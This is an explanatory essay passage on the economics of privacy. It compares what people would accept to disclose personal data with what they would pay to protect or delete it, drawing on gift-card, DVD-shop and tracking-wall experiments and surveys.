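# How people value their personal data, and what they would accept to leave it in or take it out

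## What a price for personal data measures

The economics of privacy is the study of how people and firms trade personal information for money, convenience and other goods. In the late 1970s, economists such as Richard Posner and George Stigler treated privacy largely as the concealment of unflattering facts and assumed that people would rationally seek the amount that suited them. Later researchers tried to estimate the monetary value of privacy. Businesses want these estimates to judge which protections customers would reward, and legislators need them when a privacy rule raises costs. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein note in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013) that judges have sometimes looked to them for guidance too.

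Suppose Ruth's phone has logged a year of her movements. If a mapping company does not have the log and offers to buy it, the smallest payment she would accept is the price of disclosure. If the company already has the log and is free to keep it, the most she would pay to have it erased is the price of deletion. If the company has the log but the law lets her demand erasure at any time, the smallest payment she would accept to give up that right is the price of the right to delete. All three prices concern the same log, but there is no reason to assume they are equal.

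One reason the price someone would charge to disclose data may differ from the price they would pay to delete it is that the two prices are not quite for the same thing. Deletion does not fully reverse disclosure, since the company may have sold copies in the meantime, so someone might sensibly pay little to erase a log that they would have charged a lot to reveal. The right to delete is more like an option, and its value depends on how likely the person thinks they are to want to use it one day. A firm that pays them to leave the data in place (a retention payment) is buying out that option.

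### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The other reason is the direction of the trade. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to get or keep something. The prices of disclosure and of the right to delete are WTA figures, because Ruth starts with the data or the right and the firm wants it. The price of deletion is a WTP figure.

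Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, give the textbook definitions, which carry over to data easily. Write V(y, x) for how well off Ruth is with income y, where x is 1 if the company has erased her log and 0 if it still holds it. Then:

- her WTP for erasure solves V(y − WTP, 1) = V(y, 0)
- her WTA for doing without erasure solves V(y + WTA, 0) = V(y, 1)

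Both equations compare the same two states of the world, so together they imply that Ruth's WTA at her present income equals her WTP at an income higher by the amount of the WTA. Any gap between her WTA and WTP at her present income must therefore come from how a little extra income changes what she would pay for privacy.

For small sums that effect should be tiny. Suppose Ruth would pay $5 for erasure but would want $10 to go without it. On the standard theory, a gift of $10 would raise what she is willing to pay from $5 to $10, so half the gift would go on erasing one log. Few people spend a windfall like that. Horowitz and McConnell make the same point with coffee mugs. By a first-order approximation they credit to Robert Sugden, someone whose WTA for a mug is three times her WTP would spend about $67 of a $100 lottery win on mugs. Weber (2003) traces the expectation of a small difference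 between WTA and WTP to Robert Willig, who argued in 1976 that it holds for changes in the price of a market good.

Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows willingness to accept (WTA) to greatly exceed willingness to pay (WTP) when a good has few substitutes, because no sum of money easily replaces what the owner has lost. A mug has many substitutes, but a medical history that has reached an employer arguably has none, so a wide gap for sensitive data would not by itself refute the theory. Horowitz and McConnell doubt that a lack of substitutes explains such gaps in general, since the ratios measured for health and public goods would still imply that people spend more than 90 percent of any extra income on the one good in the experiment. In practice, WTA exceeds WTP for nearly everything researchers have tested, including personal data, and by a factor of about seven on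 average in the studies Horowitz and McConnell collected. This pattern is usually called the endowment effect.

### Ways of finding the number

The easiest way to learn what Ruth's log is worth to her is to ask. Her answer is a stated valuation, an amount or attitude given in a survey, and she loses nothing by naming a high figure or agreeing that privacy matters. A revealed valuation is one that a researcher infers from a choice with real money or real data at stake. Wu, Collis and Sen (2024) planned to collect both from the same people in *Demand for Privacy from Data Brokers*, a study of firms that gather and resell personal information. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as that privacy is a fundamental human right, and decide how much of a possible cash bonus to spend on a service that deletes their data.

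In conjoint analysis, also known as a discrete-choice survey, respondents choose repeatedly between products or offers that differ in their privacy terms and in money, and researchers infer a price for the data from those choices. In the surveys that the Technology Policy Institute describes in *Privacy Preferences Differ by Gender and Age, But Not by Income*, the offers involve a wireless carrier, Facebook, a bank or a smartphone, and they vary in which data the respondent shares and how much she receives each month. For example, if as many people choose an offer that shares their bank balance for $8 a month as choose one that shares nothing and pays nothing, the implied price of a bank balance is about $8 a month for the typical respondent. Respondents don't have to name a figure, and researchers can price several kinds of data in one survey. This allowed Prince and Wallsten to compare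 six countries and six types of information in *How much is privacy worth around the world and across platforms?* (2022).

The choices are usually hypothetical, though, so the results count as stated valuations. Acquisti and colleagues raise a subtler difficulty with an influential 2007 estimate. Il-Horn Hann and co-workers had used conjoint analysis to value protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of personal information at $30.49 to $44.62 among American subjects. Conjoint studies of this kind did not separate what people would pay for protection from what they would accept to go without it, and if those amounts differ, the estimate does not establish either. Surveys with monthly payments to the respondent are less open to this objection, because their wording at least presents the respondent as a seller.

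Experiments with real stakes mainly use price lists. The participant accepts or refuses each price on a list, then the researcher draws one price at random and carries out the participant's answer to it. The random draw is meant to make the procedure incentive-compatible, meaning that answering truthfully is the participant's best choice. Price lists derive from a method that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised in 1964, which many papers call BDM after them.

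A small example shows why it works. Suppose the least Ruth would accept for her log is $32, and the prices on the list are $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, each equally likely. She might answer truthfully, ask for $45 in the hope of a better deal, or ask for only $15 for fear of missing the sale. The table gives her gain or loss at each price, with the log valued at $32.

| Price drawn | Truthful ($32) | Holds out for $45 | Settles for $15 |
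|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $20 | 0 | 0 | −$12 |
| $30 | 0 | 0 | −$2 |
| $40 | +$8 | 0 | +$8 |
| $50 | +$18 | +$18 | +$18 |
| Average | $5.20 | $3.60 | $2.40 |

If Ruth holds out for too much, she does not get a higher price and only loses the sale at $40, which she would have been glad to make. If she settles for too little, she commits herself to sales at $20 and $30 that she would regret. Haggling does not help her because her answers determine whether she trades, while the draw alone determines the price. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) gives the general argument that a false answer on any row can only replace the outcome she prefers with one she likes less, and changes nothing on the other rows. The argument requires only that people do not knowingly pick a gamble that is worse whichever way the draw falls.

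People do not always see that naming their true value is their best choice, so experimenters teach them. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) bought Facebook data from participants, who first practised by selling an imaginary gift card worth $14.50. Anyone who named another value got an error message explaining why the true one was best. The offers for the real data ran from $0 to $95, so someone who asks for $300 has truthfully shown that her price is above $95, but the $300 itself is only a stated valuation.

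A price list for WTP has the same kind of ceiling. Wu and colleagues offered the deletion service at prices from $5 to $50, having raised the top price from $25 after pilot runs. They gave each participant a 1-in-50 chance of a $50 bonus and asked how much of it they would give up for the service, so nobody had to spend their own money. Healy notes that paying out on only some people's answers does no harm in theory but may weaken the incentive in practice.

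Brown and Healy found in *Separated Decisions* that participants did not answer a price list truthfully when all the rows appeared together, but did when each row had its own screen and the order was random. Most studies still use a single list because separate screens take too long. In the four experiments in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, with 2,607 participants, WTP was highest in hypothetical questions, lower with the open-ended BDM method and lowest with price lists. BDM and price lists, the two incentivised methods, both gave lower demand than real offers at a fixed price. If that carries over to privacy, a price-list WTP for deletion is more likely to be too low than too high.

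Healy also raises a theoretical caveat that seems to me to matter more for data than for mugs, because nobody can tell Ruth the odds that her log will hurt her.

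## The gift-card experiment: paying to protect data and being paid to reveal it

To compare what people charge for their data with what they would pay to protect it, a researcher has to offer buyers and sellers the same data, sums and outcomes. Acquisti and colleagues did this with two Visa gift cards. One was worth $10, and the researchers promised not to link the shopper's name to what she bought with it. The other was worth $12, and they told her they would link her name to her purchases.

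Over three weekend days, research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh-area mall and asked women going in to fill out a short survey about spending money. The survey was a decoy that gave the assistants a reason to offer gift cards afterwards. When a shopper came out, the assistant had her print her name on a receipt and addressed her by it, so that she would notice what it meant to have a card linked to her name, but avoided words like "tracked" and "privacy". Of the 349 women who took part, 92.3 percent came back for their card.

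Some shoppers received the anonymous $10 card and could swap it for the named $12 card, which amounted to selling their future purchase records for $2. Others received the named card and could swap it for the anonymous one, which amounted to paying $2 for privacy. Two more groups held neither card and simply chose, with one or the other described first. Both bins of cards stood within arm's reach, so swapping took no effort. A fifth group chose between a named $10 card and an anonymous $12 card. The second is better on both counts, and 95.7 percent took it, so the shoppers evidently understood the task. The results for the other groups were:

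| Starting position | Shoppers | Left with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|---|
| Held the anonymous $10 card | 71 | 37 (52.1%) |
| Held no card, anonymous card described first | 83 | 35 (42.2%) |
| Held no card, named card described first | 60 | 16 (26.7%) |
| Held the named $12 card | 62 | 6 (9.7%) |

Standard theory predicts the same share in every row, because every shopper chooses between the same two outcomes, $10 with anonymity or $12 without it, whichever card she was holding. Someone who values anonymity at 50 cents should always leave with the $12 card. The textbook definitions of WTA and WTP allow a small gap because the seller and the buyer end up with different amounts of money, but that does not happen here. Hanemann's explanation, a lack of substitutes, cannot account for this gap either, because the final outcomes are identical.

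The order in which the assistants described the cards also mattered, though less. The share of shoppers choosing the anonymous card was about 15 percentage points higher when it came first, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Acquisti and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a shopper who does not know what anonymity is worth may take the card's position on the sheet as a hint.

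When asked to explain their choice, women with the $10 card mostly wrote that they did not want to give their name or be linked to their purchases, and only one mentioned safety. Women with the $12 card mostly wrote that it was more money. The researchers could see which stores the women went to afterwards, and all eight purchases at Victoria's Secret were made with named cards. That is too few to prove much, but it gives little reason to think that the women who took the extra $2 planned to buy only things like groceries.

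### From two shares to a ratio of 5.5

From a single $2 offer, we can learn whether someone values anonymity at more or less than $2, but not by how much. To get a ratio of WTA to WTP, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. The average valuation is then 0.52 × $2 = $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and about $0.19 among women who started with the named one, a ratio of 5.47. Since the $2 cancels, the ratio is just the share who chose the anonymous card in the first group divided by the share in the second. Without the earlier rounding, that is 52.1 percent divided by 9.7 percent, or 5.4.

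The assumption of zero matters much more than the assumption of $2. If everyone who took the money had valued anonymity at $1, they would have made the same choices, but the averages would be $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio only 1.4.

The ratio also depends on only six women, the ones who gave up $2 for anonymity. Because that number is so small, a conventional 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two shares is wide, from about 2.4 to about 12. The gap almost certainly exists, but its size is quite uncertain.

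Acquisti and colleagues call their figure of 5.47 markedly larger than the average of 2.92 that Horowitz and McConnell report for ordinary private goods, but 2.92 lies inside the interval around their figure. The average for all the goods in Horowitz and McConnell's review, including health and environmental goods, is about seven, which is higher than 5.47. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes the gap for personal data as larger than for any other goods, but the review does not support this. Privacy looks more like an environmental good than an ordinary private good, perhaps as one would expect of something that people rarely buy on its own.

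### People at the extremes

A longer manuscript of the study reports several further experiments, all hypothetical. In the main experiment, Acquisti and colleagues asked 240 people in Pittsburgh hospital cafeterias to imagine holding one of the two kinds of card, with the traceable card worth either $2 or $4 more. Other participants, recruited online, imagined a difference of 25 cents or $15, or a $6 payment for letting researchers record their location for a day. The table includes the real cards from the mall for comparison. The last column divides one share by the other, as in the calculation above.

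| Extra money for giving up privacy | Setting | Chose privacy, starting with it | Chose privacy, starting without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | Online, hypothetical | 72.5% | 47.8% | 1.5 |
| $2 | Cafeterias, hypothetical | 60.0% | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| $2 | Mall, real cards | 52.1% | 9.7% | 5.4 |
| $4 | Cafeterias, hypothetical | 60.0% | 41.5% | 1.4 |
| $6, for location | Online, hypothetical | 64.1% | 35.9% | 1.8 |
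| $15 | Online, hypothetical | 30.8% | 19.5% | 1.6 |

The direction is the same in every row, although the $15 difference is not statistically significant and the $4 difference is only marginally so. The ratio is large only where the cards were real. People who start with privacy refuse $2 about as often in the mall as in the cafeterias, but people who start without it are much more willing to give up $2 when the choice is hypothetical. This suggests that hypothetical questions mainly inflate WTP, though the comparison is rough because the shoppers and the cafeteria visitors were different people.

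The share of people who kept their anonymous card was 60.0 percent whether they were offered $2 or $4 to give it up. If valuations were spread evenly, the larger payment should have persuaded more people to switch. To find out how the valuations were distributed, Acquisti and colleagues asked follow-up questions with different card values. Someone who preferred an untraceable $10 card to a traceable $12 one, and would still have preferred the untraceable card if it were worth $9 but not $8, values the protection at between $3 and $4.

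The valuations formed a U-shaped distribution. In all five groups the most common valuation was at one end of the scale, below 25 cents in three groups and above $11 in the other two. Only the group that started with the traceable $12 card lacked a clear second peak, because most of its members were at the bottom. Since an open-ended top category always attracts some answers, the researchers asked the same questions about an eraser, a desk calendar and an IKEA umbrella, which each sold for $2 to $3, and the second peak disappeared.

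Their explanation is that people do not usually think about privacy, but tend to give it too much weight once something reminds them of it. John, Acquisti and Loewenstein had earlier found that a promise of anonymity can make people disclose less, apparently because it brings the risk to mind. The U-shape partly supports the ratio of 5.47. The cluster near zero supports the assumption about the women who took the money, but the cluster above $11 means that $2 is far too low for many of the others.

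### Small sums and monthly fees

In an earlier experiment with 47 people at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly students, almost everybody took the money. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007), in *When 25 Cents is too much*, gave participants a quiz and recorded their weight. Each person then made two decisions. In one, the researchers offered to pay the person to let them announce the person's quiz score or weight to everyone in the room. In the other, they would announce it unless the person paid. The price was $1 in some sessions and 25 cents in others, and people who had to pay for protection started with correspondingly more money.

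Two of 14 people refused to sell their quiz score for $1, and two of 14 refused to sell their weight. Nobody refused 25 cents. Only one person paid to keep anything private, spending $1 to protect their weight. These choices cannot show a gap between WTA and WTP, because for nearly everyone both were below the prices offered. Grossklags and Acquisti acknowledge that the announcements may also have been too mild an intrusion. The participants were young and fairly similar in weight. In an auction that Bernardo Huberman and colleagues ran with older subjects, the average price for disclosing weight was $74.06, though those subjects knew that bids could go up to $100, which may have served as an anchor.

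The hypothetical questions that followed gave very different results. On average, participants wanted $7.06 to reveal their quiz score and would pay $0.80 to protect it. They wanted an average of $2,291 to reveal how many sexual partners they had had, and would pay $12.10 to protect that information. A very small number of very large answers account for most of the $2,291, and the median difference between the two prices for this question was only $6.

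The ratio depends on how it is averaged. Among the 28 people for whom Grossklags and Acquisti could calculate it, WTA for the number of partners was on average 105.7 times WTP. But each person's WTP was on average 25 percent of their WTA, which implies a ratio of about four. About a third of participants also contradicted themselves. Fifteen named a price for their quiz score that conflicted with a choice they had just made with real money, and thirteen did so for their weight. In 22 of these 28 contradictions, the choice was about selling, and typically the person had sold the information for a dollar or less and then named a higher price on paper.

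Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* The median respondent would pay $5 a month to maintain data privacy but would demand $80 a month to allow access to the data, a ratio of 16. Winegar and Sunstein call this a "superendowment effect" because they take the usual ratio to be about two. Respondents demanded significantly more when reminded that the data included health information than when demographic information was mentioned. A few huge answers have little effect on a median, so this is better evidence of a wide gap in stated valuations than the averages from Carnegie Mellon. However, the payments were hypothetical, so no respondent had to turn down real money.

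### Why sellers ask for more than buyers offer

Acquisti and colleagues regard loss aversion as by far the best-supported explanation of gaps between WTA and WTP in general. People weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, so a woman holding the anonymous card minds losing her anonymity more than she would enjoy an extra $2, and a woman holding the named card minds losing $2 more than she would enjoy being anonymous. The results for the groups that held no card fit this account well. Across those groups, 36 percent chose anonymity, compared with 52 percent of the women who started with the anonymous card and 10 percent of those who started with the named card.

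But loss aversion should apply to any attractive feature of a card, not only to privacy. In one of the online experiments, Acquisti and colleagues replaced anonymity with convenience. The $10 card worked both online and in the mall, and the $12 card worked only in the mall. About 42 percent of those who started with the $10 card kept it, and 33 percent of those who started with the $12 card switched to the $10 card. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 102 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

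Inertia, or status quo bias, would also lead people to keep whichever card the assistant had given them. Acquisti and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the results, because 90.3 percent of the women given the $12 named card kept it, but only 52.1 percent of those given the $10 anonymous card did. I don't think this difference is much evidence against inertia. About 64 percent of the women who held no card chose the $12 one, so inertia had less to overcome among women given that card. Holding the $12 card raised the share choosing it by 26 points, and holding the $10 card lowered that share by 16. Inertia could have caused both changes. It cannot explain the effect of the order of description, since those women had no card to keep. The default settings of a website or browser similarly start people off with their data either protected or disclosed.

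The gap may also arise because people do not know what harm disclosure will do. Someone who cannot tell whether revealing a purchase log will do her no harm or a great deal may, if she is cautious, refuse both to sell it cheaply and to pay much to protect it. John Hoehn and Alan Randall proposed a related mechanism in 1987, in which people stop working out a value early because it takes effort, and their unfinished estimate of what they would pay tends to be too low. The evidence from outside privacy is mixed. Roselies Eisenberger and Martin Weber found that making a lottery's odds unknown did not change the gap, while experiments that Grossklags and Acquisti attribute to Roth suggest that the gap appears when people are unsure whether they want to trade at all.

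Cofone tested how uncertainty affects disclosure. He offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could decide at once or wait a week for more information about the site, and for some, waiting reduced the voucher by $1. People who fear their own temptation should want to commit early, whereas people who are unsure of the risk should want to keep their options open. Cofone found more support for the second pattern. This suggests that being able to change one's mind about data has a value separate from that of the data itself, and that sellers give up both. The experiment did not compare WTA with WTP.

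Some people may have answered in protest rather than reporting what the data was worth to them. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor, suggested to Loewenstein that sellers name high values to signal that "their dignity is not for sale", while buyers name low ones because they reject the idea of having to pay for full privacy. This fits the cluster above $11 in the cafeterias, which is hard to explain by any harm from tracing purchases on one small gift card. It also fits an older survey by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, in which most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid behavioural advertising and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it.

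If protest were the main cause, though, the smallest offers should provoke the most refusals even with real money. At Carnegie Mellon, all 19 people offered 25 cents took it. Online, where a refusal cost nothing, 72.5 percent said they would turn down the same sum for their purchase records. The two offers were for different data, but I would guess protest explains much of the gap in surveys and less of the gap in the mall, where a protest cost the shopper $2.

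The last explanation is that the gap comes from how the experiments are run. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that subjects misunderstand the procedure, and that the gap disappears when researchers combine anonymity, practice, training and an incentive-compatible way of asking. Roth replied that in 10 of 25 studies the same procedure produced a gap for one good and none for another, which misunderstanding alone cannot explain. In Horowitz and McConnell's review, incentive-compatible methods gave higher ratios, which is also evidence against Plott and Zeiler's explanation.

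The mall shoppers seem unlikely to have misunderstood the choice, since they did not have to name a price and nearly all of them chose the better card when one was obviously better. They lacked practice, but Acquisti and colleagues reply that people also lack it in real privacy decisions. That is a good reason to trust the experiment as a picture of how people behave, but a weaker reason to treat the resulting numbers as a measure of what privacy is worth to them, because practice might change their minds.

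### One value or two

Winegar and Sunstein conclude that policymakers should give little or no attention to people's willingness to pay for data privacy or their willingness to accept money to give it up, at least until these valuations are corrected for missing information and behavioural biases. Acquisti and colleagues are more cautious, and describe privacy preferences as malleable but not arbitrary.

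The mall results allow a rough estimate of how many women's choices depended on the card they started with. The cards were assigned at random, so the groups should have been alike at the start. If holding a card never makes anyone less inclined to keep it, then about 10 percent of the women would have chosen anonymity over $2 from either starting point, since that share gave up $2 to get it. About 48 percent would have taken the money from either starting point, since that share gave up an anonymous card for it. The remaining 42 percent would have kept whichever card they were handed.

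So most of these women had a stable view on whether anonymity was worth $2. But the median shopper did not, which is why the median price changes so much with the wording of the question. Estimates of how many people would always or never sell at a given price are likely to be more robust than estimates of what the typical person would charge.

In *Revealed Privacy Preferences*, Lee and Weber (2025) had people trade off sharing one kind of personal information against another, and checked whether each person's choices were consistent, meaning that they did not prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. Sixty-three percent of participants passed, about the same share as in experiments on other subjects. When the same people also had to put prices on sharing their information, only a third were consistent across both tasks. This suggests that many people know which disclosures they mind more but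 have trouble translating that into dollars. People who were inconsistent in the trade-offs also made costlier pricing errors, so they would do worse than others in a market for data.

If a third of people can price their data consistently and two-thirds cannot, it matters a great deal who holds the right to the data at the start. Under the Coase theorem, which economists often cite, bargaining will bring a right to whoever values it most, regardless of who had it first, if bargaining takes little time and money. Grossklags and Acquisti point out that this fails if holding the right changes what people think it is worth. Someone paid by a company not to use a legal right to deletion is in the same position as the woman with the anonymous card.

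Acquisti and colleagues also suspect that the effect reinforces itself. People who believe they have little privacy value it less and sell it more readily, which leaves them with even less. Each shopper chose only once, so the experiment supports the first step but cannot show whether the rest follow.

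## What people say about privacy and what they pay for it

The privacy paradox is the finding that people who say they care a lot about privacy still give their data away for very little. In one experiment that Cofone describes, nearly 90 percent of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90 percent agreed to hand over their full name and address for a loyalty card, so at least three-quarters of respondents must have been highly concerned and still agreed.

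Someone can mind giving out her address and still think the card is worth it, so that result alone is not very puzzling. It is stranger if concern makes no difference at all. Sarah Spiekermann and co-workers sorted people into two groups by how concerned they said they were about privacy, then sent them on a simulated online shopping trip. Both groups disclosed the same amount. If that were generally true, surveys about privacy would not help predict what people do.

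### One euro off a DVD

In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2010), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch gave 225 students in Berlin the chance to buy one DVD from either of two online shops. Both shops were invented branches of a real retailer, SilverDisc, which sells through Amazon. Both order forms required a name, postal address and email address. The Frankfurt branch also required a date of birth and monthly income, while the Cologne branch also required a year of birth and favourite colour.

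The two forms lay side by side and delivery was the same, so choosing the more private shop took no extra time or effort. The purchases were real, though everyone got €7 off. In one version of the experiment, every DVD cost a euro less at Frankfurt, and in the other the prices were equal.

In an experiment by Beresford and colleagues, 74 students bought from one of two stores, Frankfurt or Cologne, and Frankfurt asked for more personal data. When Frankfurt was a euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. The 7 percent who paid the extra euro are close to the 10 percent of mall shoppers who gave up $2 for an anonymous gift card. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne. Yet 95 percent of participants said afterwards that they were interested in protecting their personal information, and three-quarters said their interest was very strong. Students did not appear to protect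 their privacy by lying, since one left the income field blank and the rest entered plausible figures.

The result at equal prices is odd, because even a slight preference for privacy should have led people to buy from the Cologne shop. All 13 of the Frankfurt buyers who rated their shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied with them. Beresford and colleagues offer two interpretations. Either the dissatisfaction is uninformative because it is unrelated to what people chose, or the students did not choose what they preferred, as revealed-preference theory assumes people do.

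The students' answers to a narrower question make them look less confused. After the purchase, the researchers asked each buyer how willing they were to provide various pieces of information, including income and favourite colour.

| Prices | Buyer's answer | Bought from Cologne (asks for less) | Bought from Frankfurt (asks for more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Less willing to give income than colour | 17 | 8 |
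| Equal | No less willing to give income | 0 | 7 |
| Frankfurt €1 cheaper | Less willing to give income than colour | 3 | 32 |
| Frankfurt €1 cheaper | No less willing to give income | 0 | 7 |

At equal prices, 17 of the 25 buyers who were more reluctant to reveal their income chose Cologne, and none of the other seven did. A split this uneven would arise by chance about twice in a thousand times. The buyers reported their reluctance after choosing, so some may have fitted their answer to their purchase, but the simplest reading is that the concern was real and worth less than a euro to most of them. That does not explain why the other eight reluctant buyers gave their income when doing so saved them no money.

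The experiment doesn't show much more than that. Only 32 people bought at equal prices, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Cologne's share runs from about 36 to 69 percent, so the data are compatible with a two-to-one preference for the private shop. The difference in privacy was also small, since both branches belonged to the same company, three-quarters of the students had already shopped with Amazon, and a student's income is rarely very private.

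Similar experiments have found more willingness to pay. Preibusch, writing on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compares the DVD study with a 2007 study from Carnegie Mellon University, in which shoppers paid about $0.60 more to buy from a privacy-friendly retailer. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a search engine showed a coloured four-star privacy rating next to each shop, whereas Beresford and colleagues deliberately avoided drawing attention to privacy in the DVD study. In a later experiment reported by Threatpost (2012), 29 percent of buyers paid extra to avoid giving a mobile phone number. People may guard a phone number more closely than their income because they can easily imagine what will happen if a shop has it.

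### Friends' email addresses

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) also examines what people do with other people's data, whereas the students in the DVD experiment gave away only their own. The experiment was part of a project that gave MIT undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin, to be held in a digital wallet. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza in return. Students could protect their friends by entering false addresses, and the offer of pizza sharply reduced the share who did.

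Because the researchers chose at random who would be offered a pizza, the offer must have caused the difference. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much people value their own privacy, because the student would get the pizza and the friends would get any unwanted email. A campus address is also about the least sensitive thing a student could reveal about a friend. And because the experiment offered only one reward, it shows that some students would accept a small reward, but not the smallest they would accept.

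The students also had to choose among wallets that differed in how far they exposed transactions to companies, the public or the government. Athey and colleagues listed the wallets in random order, and the order alone affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up their privacy.

These findings are usually taken as further evidence that stated preferences are unreliable, but they should also reduce our confidence in people's choices. If moving a wallet up a list changes how many people use it, the number who use it isn't a reliable measure of what they want either. In the mall experiment, the order in which the assistants described the cards also seemed to affect the results.

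### Paying a newspaper not to track you

European news sites give millions of people a similar choice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a site generally needs visitors' freely given consent to track them for targeted advertising. When the regulation took effect in 2018, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard began asking visitors to accept tracking or pay for access without it, which costs €9.90 a month according to Euronews (2025). Other publishers copied the idea, as did Meta for Facebook and Instagram. Critics call the arrangement "pay or okay", while others call it "consent or pay".

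*Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) provides the best evidence on what visitors do. It uses browsing records from one of Germany's ten biggest national news outlets, where avoiding tracking costs about €4.25 a month. Seventeen months after the publisher introduced the choice, 99.06 percent of the users who had made one had accepted tracking and 0.94 percent were paying. The paying share had grown over time, and those who paid read 14.2 pages a day, compared with 5.8 for the others. The fee also removed the advertising, so some of those who paid may have cared more about avoiding adverts than avoiding tracking.

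Visitors could also leave, so Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues compared the traffic of seven German publishers in the six weeks before and after each introduced its wall. Page views fell by 0.7 percent on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of around 5 percent. More people may therefore have protected their privacy by leaving than by paying.

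Far fewer people accept tracking when refusing is free. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues put the usual acceptance rate at about 80 percent for cookie banners with a one-click refusal. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly varied the design of cookie banners, in which users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design did not push them either way. So somewhere between a fifth and nearly half of visitors decline at least some tracking when refusing is free, and about one in a hundred pays €4.25 a month to avoid it. This looks like ordinary demand, in which many people value not being tracked by a newspaper, but at less than the price of a subscription.

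The price is also much higher than what the publisher loses when someone refuses tracking. The researchers estimate that a publisher earns about €0.24 a month from a user it tracks and about €0.20 from one it does not, because advertisers pay less for untargeted adverts. Consent from a reader who would otherwise refuse is therefore worth about four cents a month, while the publisher charges €3.24 on average to remove both tracking and adverts. Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues estimate that a publisher with a million users gains €38,000, a rise of 16.4 percent, by replacing a cookie banner with a wall. Most of that gain appears to come from paying users. The 10,000 who pay add €30,400, and the 190,000 extra users who accept tracking add about €7,600. The researchers, however, attribute the gain mainly to the extra tracking.

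The walls also make readers pay to refuse, whereas with a cookie banner they can refuse for free and the publisher has to persuade them to share their data. The question becomes how much readers would pay to keep their data, rather than how much they would accept to give it up. In the gift-card experiment, that change was enough to alter the choice of about two in five women. A publisher might fairly reply that it never owed readers free articles, and that they get the articles in exchange for their data. But everyone who accepts gets the same articles, so we cannot tell who would have accepted less.

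### What visitors say they want

The campaign group noyb, which opposes these walls, argues that the near-universal consent proves manipulation because it does not match people's true wishes. Its *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) compares consent rates of 99 to 99.9 percent with studies in which 0.16 to 7 percent of participants express some acceptance of advertising or tracking. noyb assumes that the survey answers are people's true wishes, which is the point in dispute. Someone can dislike tracking and still sincerely prefer it to paying €4.25.

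noyb's *‘Pay or Okay’ study* (2025) is more informative because it changed the options. The group commissioned it ahead of European guidelines on the practice and surveyed 510 people in Austria. About two in ten agreed to tracking, yet nine in ten consented when the only alternative was to pay. When there was also a free option without tracking, seven in ten took it. Nobody had to spend any money, so the table sets these answers beside the evidence from real websites.

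| Choice offered | Real or hypothetical | Share accepting tracking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay | Real | 99% | Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues |
| Accept or pay | Hypothetical | About 90% | noyb |
| Accept or refuse for free | Real | About 80% | Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues |
| Accept or refuse for free, neutral design | Real | More than 50% (all cookies) | Farronato and colleagues |
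| Accept, pay or choose a free option without tracking | Hypothetical | At most about 30% | noyb |

Both in surveys and in practice, fewer people accept tracking when they have a free alternative. So noyb is right that the 99 percent acceptance rate does not show that people are happy with tracking. But people accept tracking much more often in practice than they say they would in the same situation. Up to one in ten of noyb's respondents said they would have paid to avoid it, while only one in a hundred paid at the German publisher, although the prices may have differed. And if seven in ten Europeans really wanted to refuse when refusing was free, it would be hard to explain why most of them accept on ordinary cookie banners.

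People may accept cookies partly because accepting is easier than refusing. Farronato and colleagues found that hiding an option behind extra clicks moved many users to whichever option was easier to reach. Someone who wants to read an article is unlikely to think for long about a banner, while a survey respondent is there to answer questions.

An independent academic survey supports the milder version of noyb's claim. *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 1,235 people chosen to represent the Dutch population. About 60 percent thought it unfair and unacceptable for a site to shut out visitors who refuse tracking, and about 20 percent thought it acceptable. When asked about free websites in general, 64 percent considered it unacceptable for a site to collect personal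 information in exchange for free use, but only 45 percent objected to a site that showed adverts. That fits the popularity of a free option without tracking, since a site could still show adverts based on the article instead of the reader. The survey did not ask about walls with a paid alternative, which did not yet exist in 2016.

The walls also offer only one decision. The Austrian data protection authority ruled in 2023 that Der Standard's version was unlawful because readers could only accept or reject everything together, when the law requires a choice about each type of processing. This also makes the walls less useful for measuring preferences. A reader who does not mind the newspaper counting her visits but objects to advertisers profiling her has to give the same answer as someone who minds neither. Avoiding tracking across many sites would also require many subscriptions, so a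 reader may sensibly refuse to pay one publisher for a small part of what she wants.

### Is there really a paradox?

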